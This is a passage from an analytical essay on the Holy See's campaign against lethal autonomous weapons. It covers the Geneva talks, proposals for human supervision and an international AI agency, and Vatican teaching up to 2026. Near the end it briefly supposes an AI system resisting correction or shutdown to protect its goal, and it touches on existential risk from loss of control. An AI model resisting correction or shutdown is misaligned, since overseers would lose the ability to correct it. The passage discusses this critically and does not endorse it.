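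Tomasi said in his spoken summary that the prohibition he advocated was concerned less with autonomy than with the combination of lethal capacity and a possible loss of effective control. This makes it broader than a ban on LAWS in one respect, because the mission said that it could cover automatic weapons that are not fully autonomous. It is narrower in another, because it might not cover a weapon that chose its own targets but behaved completely predictably. The argument from moral judgement would still apply to that weapon, and the mission did not say whether that argument or the one from loss of control should prevail when they give different answers.

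The 2016 paper partly reconciled them. It dropped innovation from the definition and described an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and acts against a target without human supervision. It named three conditions under which human control over a partly autonomous robot could be "significant": a person must be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time, all the robot's possible behaviours must be known, and the robot must work in a closed environment with known boundaries, contents and likely events. The mission illustrated the danger with the example of an unarmed repair robot in a nuclear power plant. The perimeter is well marked, but if the robot can reprogram itself, nobody can be sure what it will do among the equipment.

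The condition about the environment is the hardest of the three for a weapon to meet. Engineers can supply a fixed program and a reliable off switch, but they cannot ensure that a battlefield's contents and events are known beforehand, least of all in the cities where the mission expected most wars to be fought.

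## The 2021 proposals for a treaty and an international AI organisation

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which was to recommend what, if anything, states should do about autonomous weapons, first met in November 2017. By then the Holy See had explained at length why it thought a machine should not decide to kill, but a treaty would also need rules on what engineers may build and what officers may launch. Over the next four years the Holy See looked for a legal basis for its demand for human control. In December 2021 it proposed a standard for human supervision, a moratorium and a new international organisation for AI.

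### Jurkovič and the Martens Clause

Archbishop Jurkovič told the group's first meeting that when the human agent disappears or is hidden, this undermines both the foundation of law and the ethics of responsibility. He warned against giving robots an "electronic personality", a legal status that the European Parliament had suggested exploring earlier that year. If a court could treat the robot as the wrongdoer, the army that bought it and the company that built it could shift the blame to the robot.

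Mauri's legal study of these statements, *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, traces the argument to March 2019. By then the delegation was telling the GGE that legal systems rest on treating the human person as someone whom courts can punish and can require to make good the damage. The reference to redress is useful because most discussion of the responsibility gap is about punishment. A state can compensate a family for a death even if no commander deserves prison for it. But compensation closes part of the gap without a ban, so governments that want the weapons can offer it instead.

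The Holy See used the Martens Clause to make a legal argument against the weapons themselves. In April 2018 the delegation said that a machine might treat conduct as acceptable when no rule outlaws it, even if "dictates of morality and public conscience" forbid it. In August it called the clause a "regulating compass" for the group's work and noted that the CCW's preamble contains it. Mauri thinks the clause gives the moral objection legal standing. On his reading, it rules out the principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, so a government cannot treat the lack of a rule on autonomous weapons as permission to use them.

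That may be right, but it doesn't answer the American objection of 2014 that the clause does not by itself prohibit any weapon. The clause was written to settle a different dispute. As Mauri recounts, delegates at The Hague in 1899 were arguing over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be free to execute them, smaller states wanted them to count as combatants, and the vague wording was a compromise. Mauri also mentions the Church's ban on crossbows in 1139. A peasant with little training could shoot down a knight with one, which the knightly class found intolerable. Moral horror at a new weapon can depend heavily on whom it threatens, and governments with no prospect of building autonomous weapons may find it easier to be shocked by them.

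Jurkovič gave his best-known warning on 22 November 2018, to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties rather than to the GGE. According to Glatz in *Vatican official*, he said robotic weapons could irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, making it "more detached from human agency", and call into question the humanity of our societies. Pope Francis told the UN General Assembly almost the same thing in September 2020.

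The word "detached" suggests a gradual process. An army might first let software find possible targets, then let it rank them, then let it assign a drone to each. Officers would have less to decide after each change, though no single change would remove them. People would lose control of the whole war by delegating decisions in this way, and a rule about individual weapons might not cover that.

Jurkovič asked the parties for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit the weapons, and cited the landmine ban and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. Neither precedent is very encouraging, because states made both agreements outside the CCW, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while prohibiting them for everyone else.

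### The eleven guiding principles

The GGE completed its guiding principles in 2019. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes the one on responsibility, which begins "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", on the grounds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* summarises others, under which states should review new weapons for legality and people must interact with these systems in various ways and to various degrees so that their use complies with the law.

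The Holy See could welcome the principle on responsibility, which rejects blaming the machine, an excuse its mission had feared in 2015. But the principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon. They also do not specify how much human involvement is enough, at what stage it is needed, or which person is accountable.

Suppose an officer sends a munition to circle over a valley for six hours and attack any vehicle that matches a stored profile. Her army has reviewed the weapon, she acts within a chain of command, and she accepts responsibility for the result. She appears to have satisfied the principles, which mainly require that a person can be held responsible afterwards. But she never considered any of the vehicles the munition destroys, and the Holy See wants a person to make the judgement to attack.

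In 2021 the GGE tried to be more specific and made little progress. Austria and Cuba objected that "human responsibility" was not a legal term, because the criminal liability of a soldier differs from other kinds of accountability. Most delegations wanted the group to adopt "human control" as its standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that refused. The dispute over wording reflected a disagreement about the law. France, Japan, Russia and the United States held that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Austria, Brazil, the ICRC and the Holy See replied that the law requires value judgements that humans cannot delegate.

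### Swarms of small drones

On 3 August 2021, the opening day of that year's session, the Holy See warned of "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini-drones", according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican* (2021). These small armed aircraft fly in groups and destroy themselves when they strike. The Holy See gave two reasons for considering them especially dangerous in cities.

One was bias, since a drone that learns to recognise targets from a limited set of examples may pick up a pattern that nobody intended. If most of the armed vehicles in its training images were pickup trucks, it may attack a civilian's pickup truck. Every drone in a swarm has the same error, so one bad pattern can cause dozens of wrong strikes within minutes. Several other delegations raised algorithmic bias that year, mostly because they worried that the weapons would reproduce social prejudice. Russia and the United States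 thought it premature to include the subject in the group's recommendations.

The Holy See also said that the "stochastic", or random, nature of a swarm could lead to excessive injuries and indiscriminate effects. Each drone may adjust its path to its neighbours and to what it detects, so the people who release the swarm may know roughly where it will spread but not which street each drone will enter.

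Randomness alone is a weak objection, since artillery shells also scatter. But gunners know from test firings how widely their shells scatter, and can aim so that a hospital lies outside that area. A swarm's behaviour depends on the streets, vehicles and people it meets, so its operators learn less from tests on an empty range. The objection is therefore strong against using swarms in cities, where the Holy See applied it, and much weaker against using them on a column of tanks in open country.

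National Catholic Register reports that the US Army was already working on a similar weapon, a missile that would release mini-drones to find and destroy vehicles, large guns and ammunition stores. It also cites Zachary Kallenborn, who argued in a 2020 paper for a US Air Force research centre that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they can cause mass harm and would probably be indiscriminate for the foreseeable future.

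A missile that scatters small munitions resembles the weapons banned by the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the Holy See helped to write. But the convention exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each is designed to detect and engage a single target object. The negotiators therefore treated a munition's ability to find its own target as a protection for civilians, whereas by 2021 the Holy See regarded much the same ability as a threat to them. The two positions are compatible if the difference lies in the number of munitions or in whether they learn, but a treaty would have to specify that distinction.

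On 4 August the delegation called for "meaningful human control over weapon systems" and a cautious, preventive approach. It warned that the new weapons would otherwise force every state to reassess its military capabilities. The next day it spoke of an "imperative duty to act urgently", repeating almost word for word a sentence Jurkovič had used in 2018.

### What a treaty might prohibit

By the autumn of 2021 other participants had more detailed proposals. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least 20 individual states, and the Non-Aligned Movement, that argued for new law at or around the September session. Support was growing for a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The table shows several of the positions, as Bruun and Human Rights Watch describe them.

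| Who | What to prohibit | What to do about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The GGE's chair, drawing on France and Germany | Fully autonomous weapons | Regulate partially autonomous weapons |
| ICRC | Unpredictable weapons, and those that target people | Regulate them to preserve human control |
| Human Rights Watch | Weapons that by nature lack meaningful human control, and those that target people | Impose duties to ensure they are never used without such control |
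| United States | Nothing new | Agree a non-binding code of conduct |
| Russia | Nothing new | Rely on existing law, perhaps with a manual |

Several delegations doubted that anyone could sort weapons by their degree of autonomy. Delegations came close to agreeing to regulate weapons according to how armies use them, and to prohibit any that nobody could use lawfully. That prohibition would have required little new of governments, because humanitarian law already forbids such weapons. The proposal to prohibit weapons that target people went much further, since it would apply even to a weapon that identified soldiers perfectly.

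In a 2017 volume edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, two staff members of the Holy See's mission favoured prohibiting research on armed robots that learn or reprogram themselves with no human supervision. They did not oppose weapons that a person supervises. Their position resembles a two-tier treaty, but what it would prohibit depends on what counts as supervision.

Dominique Lambert, the Belgian professor who wrote the main study in that volume, allowed for indirect supervision. A commander might set the area where the machine operates and the actions it can take, and arrange for it to stop automatically or return to direct human supervision. Its programmers could write software that keeps all its actions within limits without dictating each choice. Mauri takes the Holy See to require human control in each engagement, which is stricter. He would count a weapon as autonomous even when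 a person is watching it, if it acts too fast for that person to react. The officer with the munition over the valley might be acting properly by Lambert's standard, but she would not be by Mauri's.

### Adequate, meaningful and consistent supervision

The Holy See submitted a working paper, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", to the Sixth Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021. UNODA dates the document 20 December, three days after the conference closed. The phrase "normative and operational framework" comes from the GGE's mandate, so by using it in the title the Holy See presented its ethics as a contribution to the work states had given the group. Balestrero (2024) later cited the paper in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero, Permanent Observer to the United Nations* for the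 Holy See's familiar claim that no algorithm can replicate moral judgement.

Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, presented the Holy See's proposals in a speech to the conference on 15 December. Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* reports that Putzer asked for negotiations on a binding agreement, a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime, and "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision". He explained each adjective separately.

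Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with humanitarian law. In practice, this duty falls mostly on commanders, who decide where and when to use a weapon. This standard describes a result but not how to achieve it, so a government confident in its software could claim to meet it already.

Putzer used "meaningful supervision" to mean that concern for the human person must guide research, development and use, even where no specific rule applies, and he cited the Martens Clause on this point. This extends the demand to designers, which matters because an operator cannot question a target if the engineers did not set up her screen to show why the software proposed it. But the requirement is very general as a legal duty, and an engineer could accept it and still not know whether to include a self-learning component.

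Consistent supervision means that a weapon must never be able to contradict the main purpose or result that human authority has prescribed for its use. This is the most exact of the three requirements and the closest to worries about losing control of AI. In 2015 the mission had demanded an assurance that a robot would never do anything its user had forbidden. Putzer's requirement is easier to meet because it refers only to the main purpose. A drone sent to destroy an ammunition store could choose its own route, but it must not be able to abandon the store and attack a bridge.

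The consistency requirement addresses machines that depart from their orders, so it does not obviously cover mistakes. A drone that bombs a school after misclassifying it as an ammunition store is still serving the purpose its commander set. The duty of adequate supervision has to cover such errors.

Putzer's explanations also do not deal directly with the officer who approves a list of targets faster than she can read it. A treaty that set a minimum time for considering each target would go further towards preventing loss by delegation. The Holy See had asked for "control" in August but now asked for "supervision", and this change may also cause trouble. A supervisor may only watch and step in when something goes wrong, which is less than most supporters of meaningful human control want. States were already arguing over "control", "judgement" and "involvement", so adding another term probably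 did not help.

Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force general who teaches ethics at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university, objected to the idea of a treaty. He said in *Push to ban ‘killer robots’ gets a boost from the Vatican* (Sadowski, 2021) that it would be almost impossible to verify rules on how a weapon uses AI. This is a reasonable objection, because inspectors can count missiles, but an army could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one with a software update after they had left. Latiff preferred to rely on legal reviews of new weapons and an agreement among the leading military powers not to spread the technology.

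Jonathan Frerichs of the Catholic peace organisation Pax Christi International took a different view, comparing the campaign, in remarks to Sadowski, to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which took effect in January 2021 without any of the nuclear powers. His comparison is a better reply to the complaint that great powers will stay out than to Latiff's. If nobody can verify compliance, a treaty may still shame a government whose violations come to light, but it will not reassure a rival that fears secret violations.

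### An international organisation for AI

In the same speech, Putzer proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence. It would facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses" and ensure that every state had the right to take part.

The phrasing closely follows Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In return, states without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA therefore both helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. Putzer's proposal covered the sharing of technology but, as Zengarini reports it, not the inspections.

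The omission matters because sharing technology can help a weapons programme. India built its first nuclear device, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The risk is greater with AI, because software that recognises vehicles for a traffic authority needs little change to recognise them for a drone. The Holy See had warned in 2014 that others would easily copy autonomous weapons. It also had good reason to want sharing, because it feared that an AI arms race would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. An organisation could serve both aims by making access to technology conditional on accepting limits on weapons.

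The Holy See later gave the organisation a protective role as well. L'Osservatore Romano's *AI at the service of humanity and integral development* (2023) reports that in February of that year the Vatican undersecretary Di Giovanni suggested an "International Agency for Artificial Intelligence". It would help all states to share in peaceful technology, and would also try to prevent "nefarious uses of AI" and limit its unintended consequences. The new name and wider role make the proposed body more like the IAEA. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, backed the idea of an international AI organisation at the General Assembly that September, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). He also repeated Putzer's three adjectives, applying them to "oversight".

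Even with a mandate to inspect, such an agency would have a harder job than the IAEA. Making nuclear weapons requires uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and which inspectors can measure. Large data centres are also fairly easy to find, so an agency might keep track of the most powerful AI systems. But the software in a small attack drone can run on a cheap chip and is easy to copy. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore be better suited to overseeing the largest civilian systems than to policing the weapons that prompted the Holy See's proposal.

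The broader idea gained support outside the Vatican. In a July 2023 speech, reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN body on AI. He named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN's panel of climate scientists as possible models. These models differ greatly, since the climate panel assesses research and has no power to inspect anyone. As a first step, Guterres set up an advisory board.

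### What the Review Conference decided

The GGE was due to give the Review Conference substantial recommendations. It met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a political declaration recording what the group had agreed, followed by a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on the weapons. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted something more ambitious than a restatement of the guiding principles. Russia opposed the plan entirely and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

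The group finished on 8 December with only a few agreed paragraphs, one of which recorded that the group had reached no consensus on its conclusions. The text meant for the declaration became a summary in the chair's own name, which carried less weight. On 15 December, Putzer expressed the Holy See's disappointment at this result.

Informal talks then produced a compromise, which the conference adopted before it closed on 17 December. The GGE would continue in 2022, with ten days of meetings to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Most delegations had wanted 15 or 20 days. The conference did not open negotiations on a treaty. Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement, saying that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". In its closing statement, the ICRC urged states to achieve tangible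 results towards binding rules the following year (ICRC, 2021).

The Holy See could have used the same veto against a mandate it must have found weak. That would probably have ended the only talks in which Russia, the United States, China and India were all taking part. Human Rights Watch had advised states to start negotiations elsewhere, in a separate process or through the General Assembly, if the conference failed to approve them. The Holy See had done this over cluster munitions in 2007, but it let the 2021 mandate pass. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the Holy See was still asking for a moratorium in Geneva more than four years later.

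## Pope Francis's appeal to the G7 in 2024 and the doctrinal note of 2025

Until 2020 the Holy See's diplomats did most of the arguing against autonomous weapons. Over the next four years Pope Francis took up their case, often using their wording, and put it to heads of government. In January 2025 two Vatican departments restated it in a doctrinal note.

### From the diplomats to the pope

Francis at first gave the subject a single sentence. In *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Seventy-Fifth Meeting*, Francis (2020) told the UN General Assembly that lethal autonomous weapons "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency". Jurkovič had said almost the same in Geneva two years earlier. The sentence was part of a complaint about distrust between states and the decline of cooperation. Francis asked for nothing specific on these weapons, though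 a few lines later he asked governments to support the nuclear disarmament treaties.

He said much more in a message devoted entirely to AI, written for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) wrote that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" and that the human capacity for moral judgement is "more than a complex collection of algorithms". Tomasi had made a similar argument in 2014. Francis also demanded "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapons, a formula Archbishop Gallagher had used at the UN ten weeks earlier. He did not call for a ban on the weapons, but he called for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". Such a treaty would be far broader than anything the CCW could produce, since the CCW deals only with weapons.

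In the same message Francis also applied the word "control" to people rather than machines, warning that those who try to overcome every limit through technology, out of "an obsessive desire to control everything", risk "losing control over ourselves". An engineer who worries about losing control of an AI system wants more control over it, whereas Francis thought the wish for total control was part of the problem. The two views are compatible, because a person can want a reliable off switch without wanting to escape every human limit.

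The Holy See's diplomats then began quoting the pope. Merlo (2024) reports in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* that Archbishop Balestrero cited the message to the GGE in March. He added that machines, "being objects and not subjects", cannot truly think, feel, decide or answer for what they do.

A month later, the Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) went a little further. Its delegation told the UN Disarmament Commission in New York that these weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law". This suggests that only a moral subject can comply with the law, so even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon could not. A military lawyer could reply that it is soldiers who comply with the law, not their rifles, and that the question is whether a commander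 can comply while using a weapon that selects its own targets.

### The speech at Borgo Egnazia

On 14 June 2024 Francis addressed the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. Italy had invited him to a special session on AI. He was the first pope to speak at a G7 summit, according to PBS News' *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address G7 summit* (2024).

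The G7 summit gave Francis access to governments that had resisted his diplomats' case in Geneva in 2021. The Vatican's programme for the day included private meetings with the leaders of four of them: the United States, Canada, India and Turkey.

Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, began by calling AI "above all else a tool", whose benefits and harms depend on how people use it. He then qualified this by contrasting AI with a knife, which the person holding it controls. AI can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make choices independently of its user to reach a goal.

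In his speech to the G7, Francis distinguished a choice from a decision. A machine, he said, makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either defined criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". He called a decision "a more strategic element of a choice" and said it demands a practical evaluation. He connected this with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' term for practical wisdom, which the Geneva mission had called prudence in 2015. Later in the speech he added that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes.

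Francis's main example came from the courts. Some judges use software when they consider whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. The software estimates how likely he is to reoffend from factors such as his offence and his behaviour in prison, and it may also have access to his ethnic origin or credit rating. Francis distinguished the software's choice of a category for the prisoner from the decision, which the judge must still make. But he warned that this method sometimes risks leaving the decision to the machine in practice. He evidently thought that a judge who signs whatever the program recommends has not made a decision. The same is true of an officer who approves every target on her screen.

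Francis devoted only a few lines to weapons. He said it was urgent to "reconsider the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". He then said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

Francis's request for a ban was milder than some earlier requests by the Holy See's diplomats. He asked for the use of the weapons to be banned "ultimately", without setting a date, and for their development to be reconsidered. In 2015 the Holy See's mission had wanted to prohibit even research into them.

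The last sentence is stricter than it looks because it forbids machines to *choose* to kill. Francis had just explained that machines choose and only people decide, so a rule against machines *deciding* to kill would prohibit nothing. His wording covers real autonomous weapons, which the GGE on LAWS describes as able to "identify, select, and engage a target". Selecting a target according to criteria is what Francis meant by a technical choice. If he meant "choose" strictly, his rule would forbid an officer to let a weapon select which soldiers to attack, even after careful thought before the launch.

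It is less clear how the sentence applies to a munition that selects a radar and kills the crew inside, because the weapon's target is an object but people die as a result of its selection. The ICRC had addressed such cases in 2021 by proposing to prohibit weapons that target people and regulate the others. Francis did not say whether he would accept that division.

Immediately after the passage on weapons, Francis said that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers", especially since AI programs would probably soon communicate directly with one another to improve their performance. This worry about unforeseen behaviour differs from his objection to the weapons. An officer who lets a weapon select its targets gives up a decision she could have kept, but if programs change one another in ways nobody anticipated, there may have been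 no moment when anyone could have kept full control. Francis appealed for shared ethical principles and "healthy politics" but proposed no specific remedy. This worry fits poorly with his opening claim that the good or harm AI does will depend on its use.

### Balestrero takes the speech to Geneva

Balestrero opened his statement to the GGE on 26 August 2024 by quoting Francis's appeal. He then went further than the pope, asking for a "solid legally binding instrument" and an immediate moratorium on development and use. He also complained that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for ever more sophisticated weapons.

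He was flexible about the structure of a treaty. He supported the chair's plan to identify which weapons are wholly or partly incompatible with humanitarian law and then prohibit or restrict them accordingly. This is in effect the two-tier approach, and it might permit some weapons that choose their targets. The Holy See's delegation seems to have treated Francis's sentence as a principle to aim for while working with a draft that might not fully satisfy it.

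Balestrero also said that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities". Few governments would disagree, and the statement supports a ban less than it may appear to. The United States had made much the same point in 2014 when it objected to describing weapons as making decisions, but Balestrero treated the point as a reason to insist on human involvement. He welcomed the references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the chair's draft, but wanted "more clarity and common understanding" of both terms.

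He offered Francis's distinction as a help, joining two passages that are far apart in the speech so that a decision became a practical evaluation that also considers values and duties. This improves on Francis's phrase "a more strategic element of a choice", which a defence ministry could easily exploit by saying that the general makes the strategic decision to hold a valley, while the weapon makes technical choices about which vehicles to hit. It is harder to say that the general has considered her duties to the people in those vehicles if she knows nothing about them. But the distinction still does not specify how much she must know or how recently she must have learned it, and the delegations needed to negotiate those details.

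Balestrero also cited, almost in passing, a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna that April as evidence of a growing "conscience publique" that governments could not ignore. The phrase recalls the Martens Clause, which appeals to public conscience. If the clause has the legal force that the Holy See claims for it, evidence of public opinion matters legally. A conference is rather weak evidence, though, because people who attend one on regulating autonomous weapons are likely to be worried about them already.

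### The authority of *Antiqua et nova*

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, dated 28 January 2025, is a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Two dicasteries, or departments, issued it together, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, describes it in a work also titled *Antiqua et nova* as a doctrinal note that summarises the Vatican's various earlier statements on AI.

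Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. In a 1990 instruction, the doctrinal department held that documents it issues with the pope's express approval share in his ordinary teaching authority. Catholics therefore cannot dismiss the note as the opinion of Vatican staff. But Francis did not use the formula by which a pope makes a department's document his own act, so the note ranks below an encyclical. It is not infallible, and a later pope could revise it. Its authority also varies from sentence to sentence, because moral principles bind Catholics in a way that reports of some scientists' views do not.

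### What the note teaches about war

Six of the note's 117 paragraphs, numbers 98 to 103, deal with war. Most of their content comes from Francis, but the two departments made some changes.

In paragraph 99, *Antiqua et Nova* connects the old argument about easier wars with just war teaching. It says that autonomous weapons make war "more viable" and so work against the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. This gives the argument a firmer place in Catholic doctrine than it had in Tomasi's speeches. But the argument still applies to remote warfare in general, and the same paragraph repeats Francis's complaint about remote control.

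Paragraph 100 deals with LAWS by name. In his peace message Francis had called research in this area "a cause for grave ethical concern". The departments applied those words to the weapons themselves, because the weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. They repeated Francis's call to reconsider developing the weapons and to prohibit their use, along with his sentence from the G7. In a footnote they also cited a statement the Holy See's delegation had made to the Disarmament Commission nine months earlier, in April 2024, which had itself quoted the pope.

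Paragraph 101 moves from these weapons to the survival of humanity. It states that "it is a small step from machines that can kill autonomously with precision" to others "capable of large-scale destruction". For this reason, "some AI researchers have expressed concerns" that such technology poses an "existential risk" because it has "the potential to act in ways that could threaten the survival" of whole regions "or even of humanity itself". The paragraph adds that this danger "demands serious attention".

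The departments did not name the researchers or cite their work. The paragraph's two footnotes both refer to Church documents. One cites *Fratelli tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical, for a phrase about the uncontrollable destructive power that technology gives to war. The other cites *Gaudium et spes*, a 1965 document of the Second Vatican Council, for its call to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude". The council was responding to the weapons of mass destruction of its day.

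The note therefore reports the researchers' concern and endorses it only in part. The departments asserted the "small step" themselves, and by writing "this danger" they accepted that some danger exists. They did not say that a catastrophe is likely or that the researchers are right about how it would happen. In paragraph 102 they wrote that the "theoretical risks of AI deserve attention" but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is misuse by people with malicious intentions. Some readers missed that the note attributed the concern to researchers. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) presented the existential risk as part of Francis's own case for banning the weapons.

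It is also doubtful that the "small step" is what worries the researchers. Precise weapons can cause mass destruction if enough of them are built, as Kallenborn argued about swarms. That danger comes from scale, and it could arise even if every drone did exactly what its operators intended. Researchers who write about existential risk from AI are often more concerned with systems that pursue the wrong goals and that people cannot correct, and such a system need not begin as a weapon. The phrase "act in ways" suggests this second danger, but the footnotes concern only the first.

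In paragraph 103, the departments called for a "clear stand" against applications of technology that inherently threaten human life and dignity, and for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" whenever anyone develops or fields weapons that use AI. They evidently did not mean to condemn every military use of AI, since they would have had no reason to ask for scrutiny of uses they had already ruled out.

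### Choosing and deciding over many steps

Francis's distinction fits the radar-hunting Harpy well, since it would be odd to call its selection of a target a decision. The distinction is harder to apply to a system that plans and acts over many steps.

Suppose a commander orders such a system to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river before dawn. The system compares several options and selects one, destroying the main bridge. It sends a drone to inspect the bridge, detects ambulances on it, and postpones the strike for twenty minutes until they are across. In that time forty enemy soldiers also cross, and they kill nine of the defenders.

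This system has done much of what Francis reserved for people. It handled both the strategic and technical parts of the problem, responded to particular circumstances, and, through its design or training, gave weight to the duty to spare the wounded. If "decision" means a kind of reasoning, the system made one. Francis could not safely reply that machines only recombine what they have found, as he said of generative AI in the same speech, because this is no longer true of the best systems.

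In the Catholic view, the system lacks a conscience. The Vatican says in its note that only the human being is "truly a moral agent", who acts freely and accepts the consequences. Leo XIV later made the same point in a passage quoted by the US bishops' conference (USCCB), writing that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation, for it involves conscience". Read this way, the distinction between humans and machines mostly restates the belief that machines have no conscience and gives a sceptic no new reason to accept it.

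Nothing an AI did could count against that belief either. In a footnote, the departments wrote that a future AI might appear truly intelligent but would "still remain functional in nature". Elsewhere, however, they wrote that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which seems to leave open whether it might one day. Francis, by contrast, had written that autonomous weapons can *never* be morally responsible.

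The best reply is to ask what the people did rather than describe the machine. Postponing the strike may have been right, and a good officer might have done the same. But no person weighed the safety of the people in the ambulances against the lives of the defenders. If a staff officer had made the plan, the families of the nine could ask him why. He could have refused to carry it out, and he would have to live with the result. The commander can tell them only that she gave the order and the system ranked this plan highest. *Antiqua et nova* says that people who use AI are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". The families can therefore blame the commander, but she still cannot give them reasons for the decision.

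On this reading, the distinction becomes more useful as machines improve. A system that takes more steps between the order and the strike will settle more questions about whose life to risk and for what. One can ask which person decided each question. If nobody did, people have lost control by delegating the decision to the machine, however well it reasoned.

A drawback of this reply is that it would allow a commander to adopt a plan made entirely by a machine, provided she had studied it and made its reasons her own. Francis's example of the judge suggests that he could accept this in a courtroom. In war it would often be impractical, since a plan with hundreds of steps may take longer to study than the fighting allows. Allowing such a plan would also conflict with the strict reading of his sentence about machines choosing to kill if the plan left the system to select human targets during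 the attack.

The distinction helps less if the system stops serving the commander's purpose. In paragraph 45 of the note, the departments wrote that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", but conceded that people may become less able to maintain control as the systems become more capable of learning independently. A system could resist correction without having a conscience or making a decision in Francis's sense. It would need only a goal that shutting it down would frustrate and some way to prevent the shutdown.

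## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical Magnifica humanitas, May 2026

The Vatican's 2025 note acknowledged that AI systems may become harder for people to control as they learn more on their own. Leo XIV returned to the problem in *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and presented at the Vatican ten days later. In paragraph 98 he describes AI systems as more "cultivated" than built, and as poorly understood.

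This is a fair account of how engineers now make them. Programmers wrote each rule that an older missile follows. To train a neural network, engineers choose a structure, collect examples and let a procedure adjust billions of numbers until the results are good enough. They can test what the network does but often cannot explain why. This makes the bias that the Holy See warned of in 2021 hard to find. An inspector might find a bad rule in ordinary software by reading the code. If training led a drone to target civilian pickup trucks, there would be no written rule to find, and only a test with such trucks would reveal the problem.

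The Geneva mission's 2015 argument suited software that follows written rules, so Leo's description brings the Holy See's case closer to the machines armies are now buying. He discusses weapons much later, in the fifth chapter, which Angelus News' *Pope Leo* (2026) summarises at length.

### What "disarming" AI means

At the encyclical's presentation on 25 May, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and that he had chosen the strong word deliberately. In his address, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

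In paragraph 110, Leo defines disarming AI as freeing it from the mentality of "armed" competition, which he considers economic and cognitive as well as military. His example is the race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets to gain commercial or geopolitical dominance. He also wants to break monopolies over the technology and open it to public debate. The comparison with nuclear disarmament can mislead, because that means dismantling warheads and Leo does not want anyone to dismantle AI.

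By this definition, a company can be "armed" without making weapons. Suppose two firms are about to release new models, and each cuts six weeks of safety tests because it expects the other to do the same. Both might prefer that everyone test properly, but neither will delay its release alone. Leo writes that "merely regulating" AI is insufficient, yet a law requiring both firms to complete the six weeks of tests would solve this particular problem. His point is stronger when applied to the firms' power, because the law would leave them just as dominant.

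Leo's wish to make AI "accessible" is also in tension with the weapons campaign. A model that anyone can download is free from monopoly, but an armed group can also use it in a drone. The Holy See's diplomats have warned since 2014 that others could easily copy autonomous weapons.

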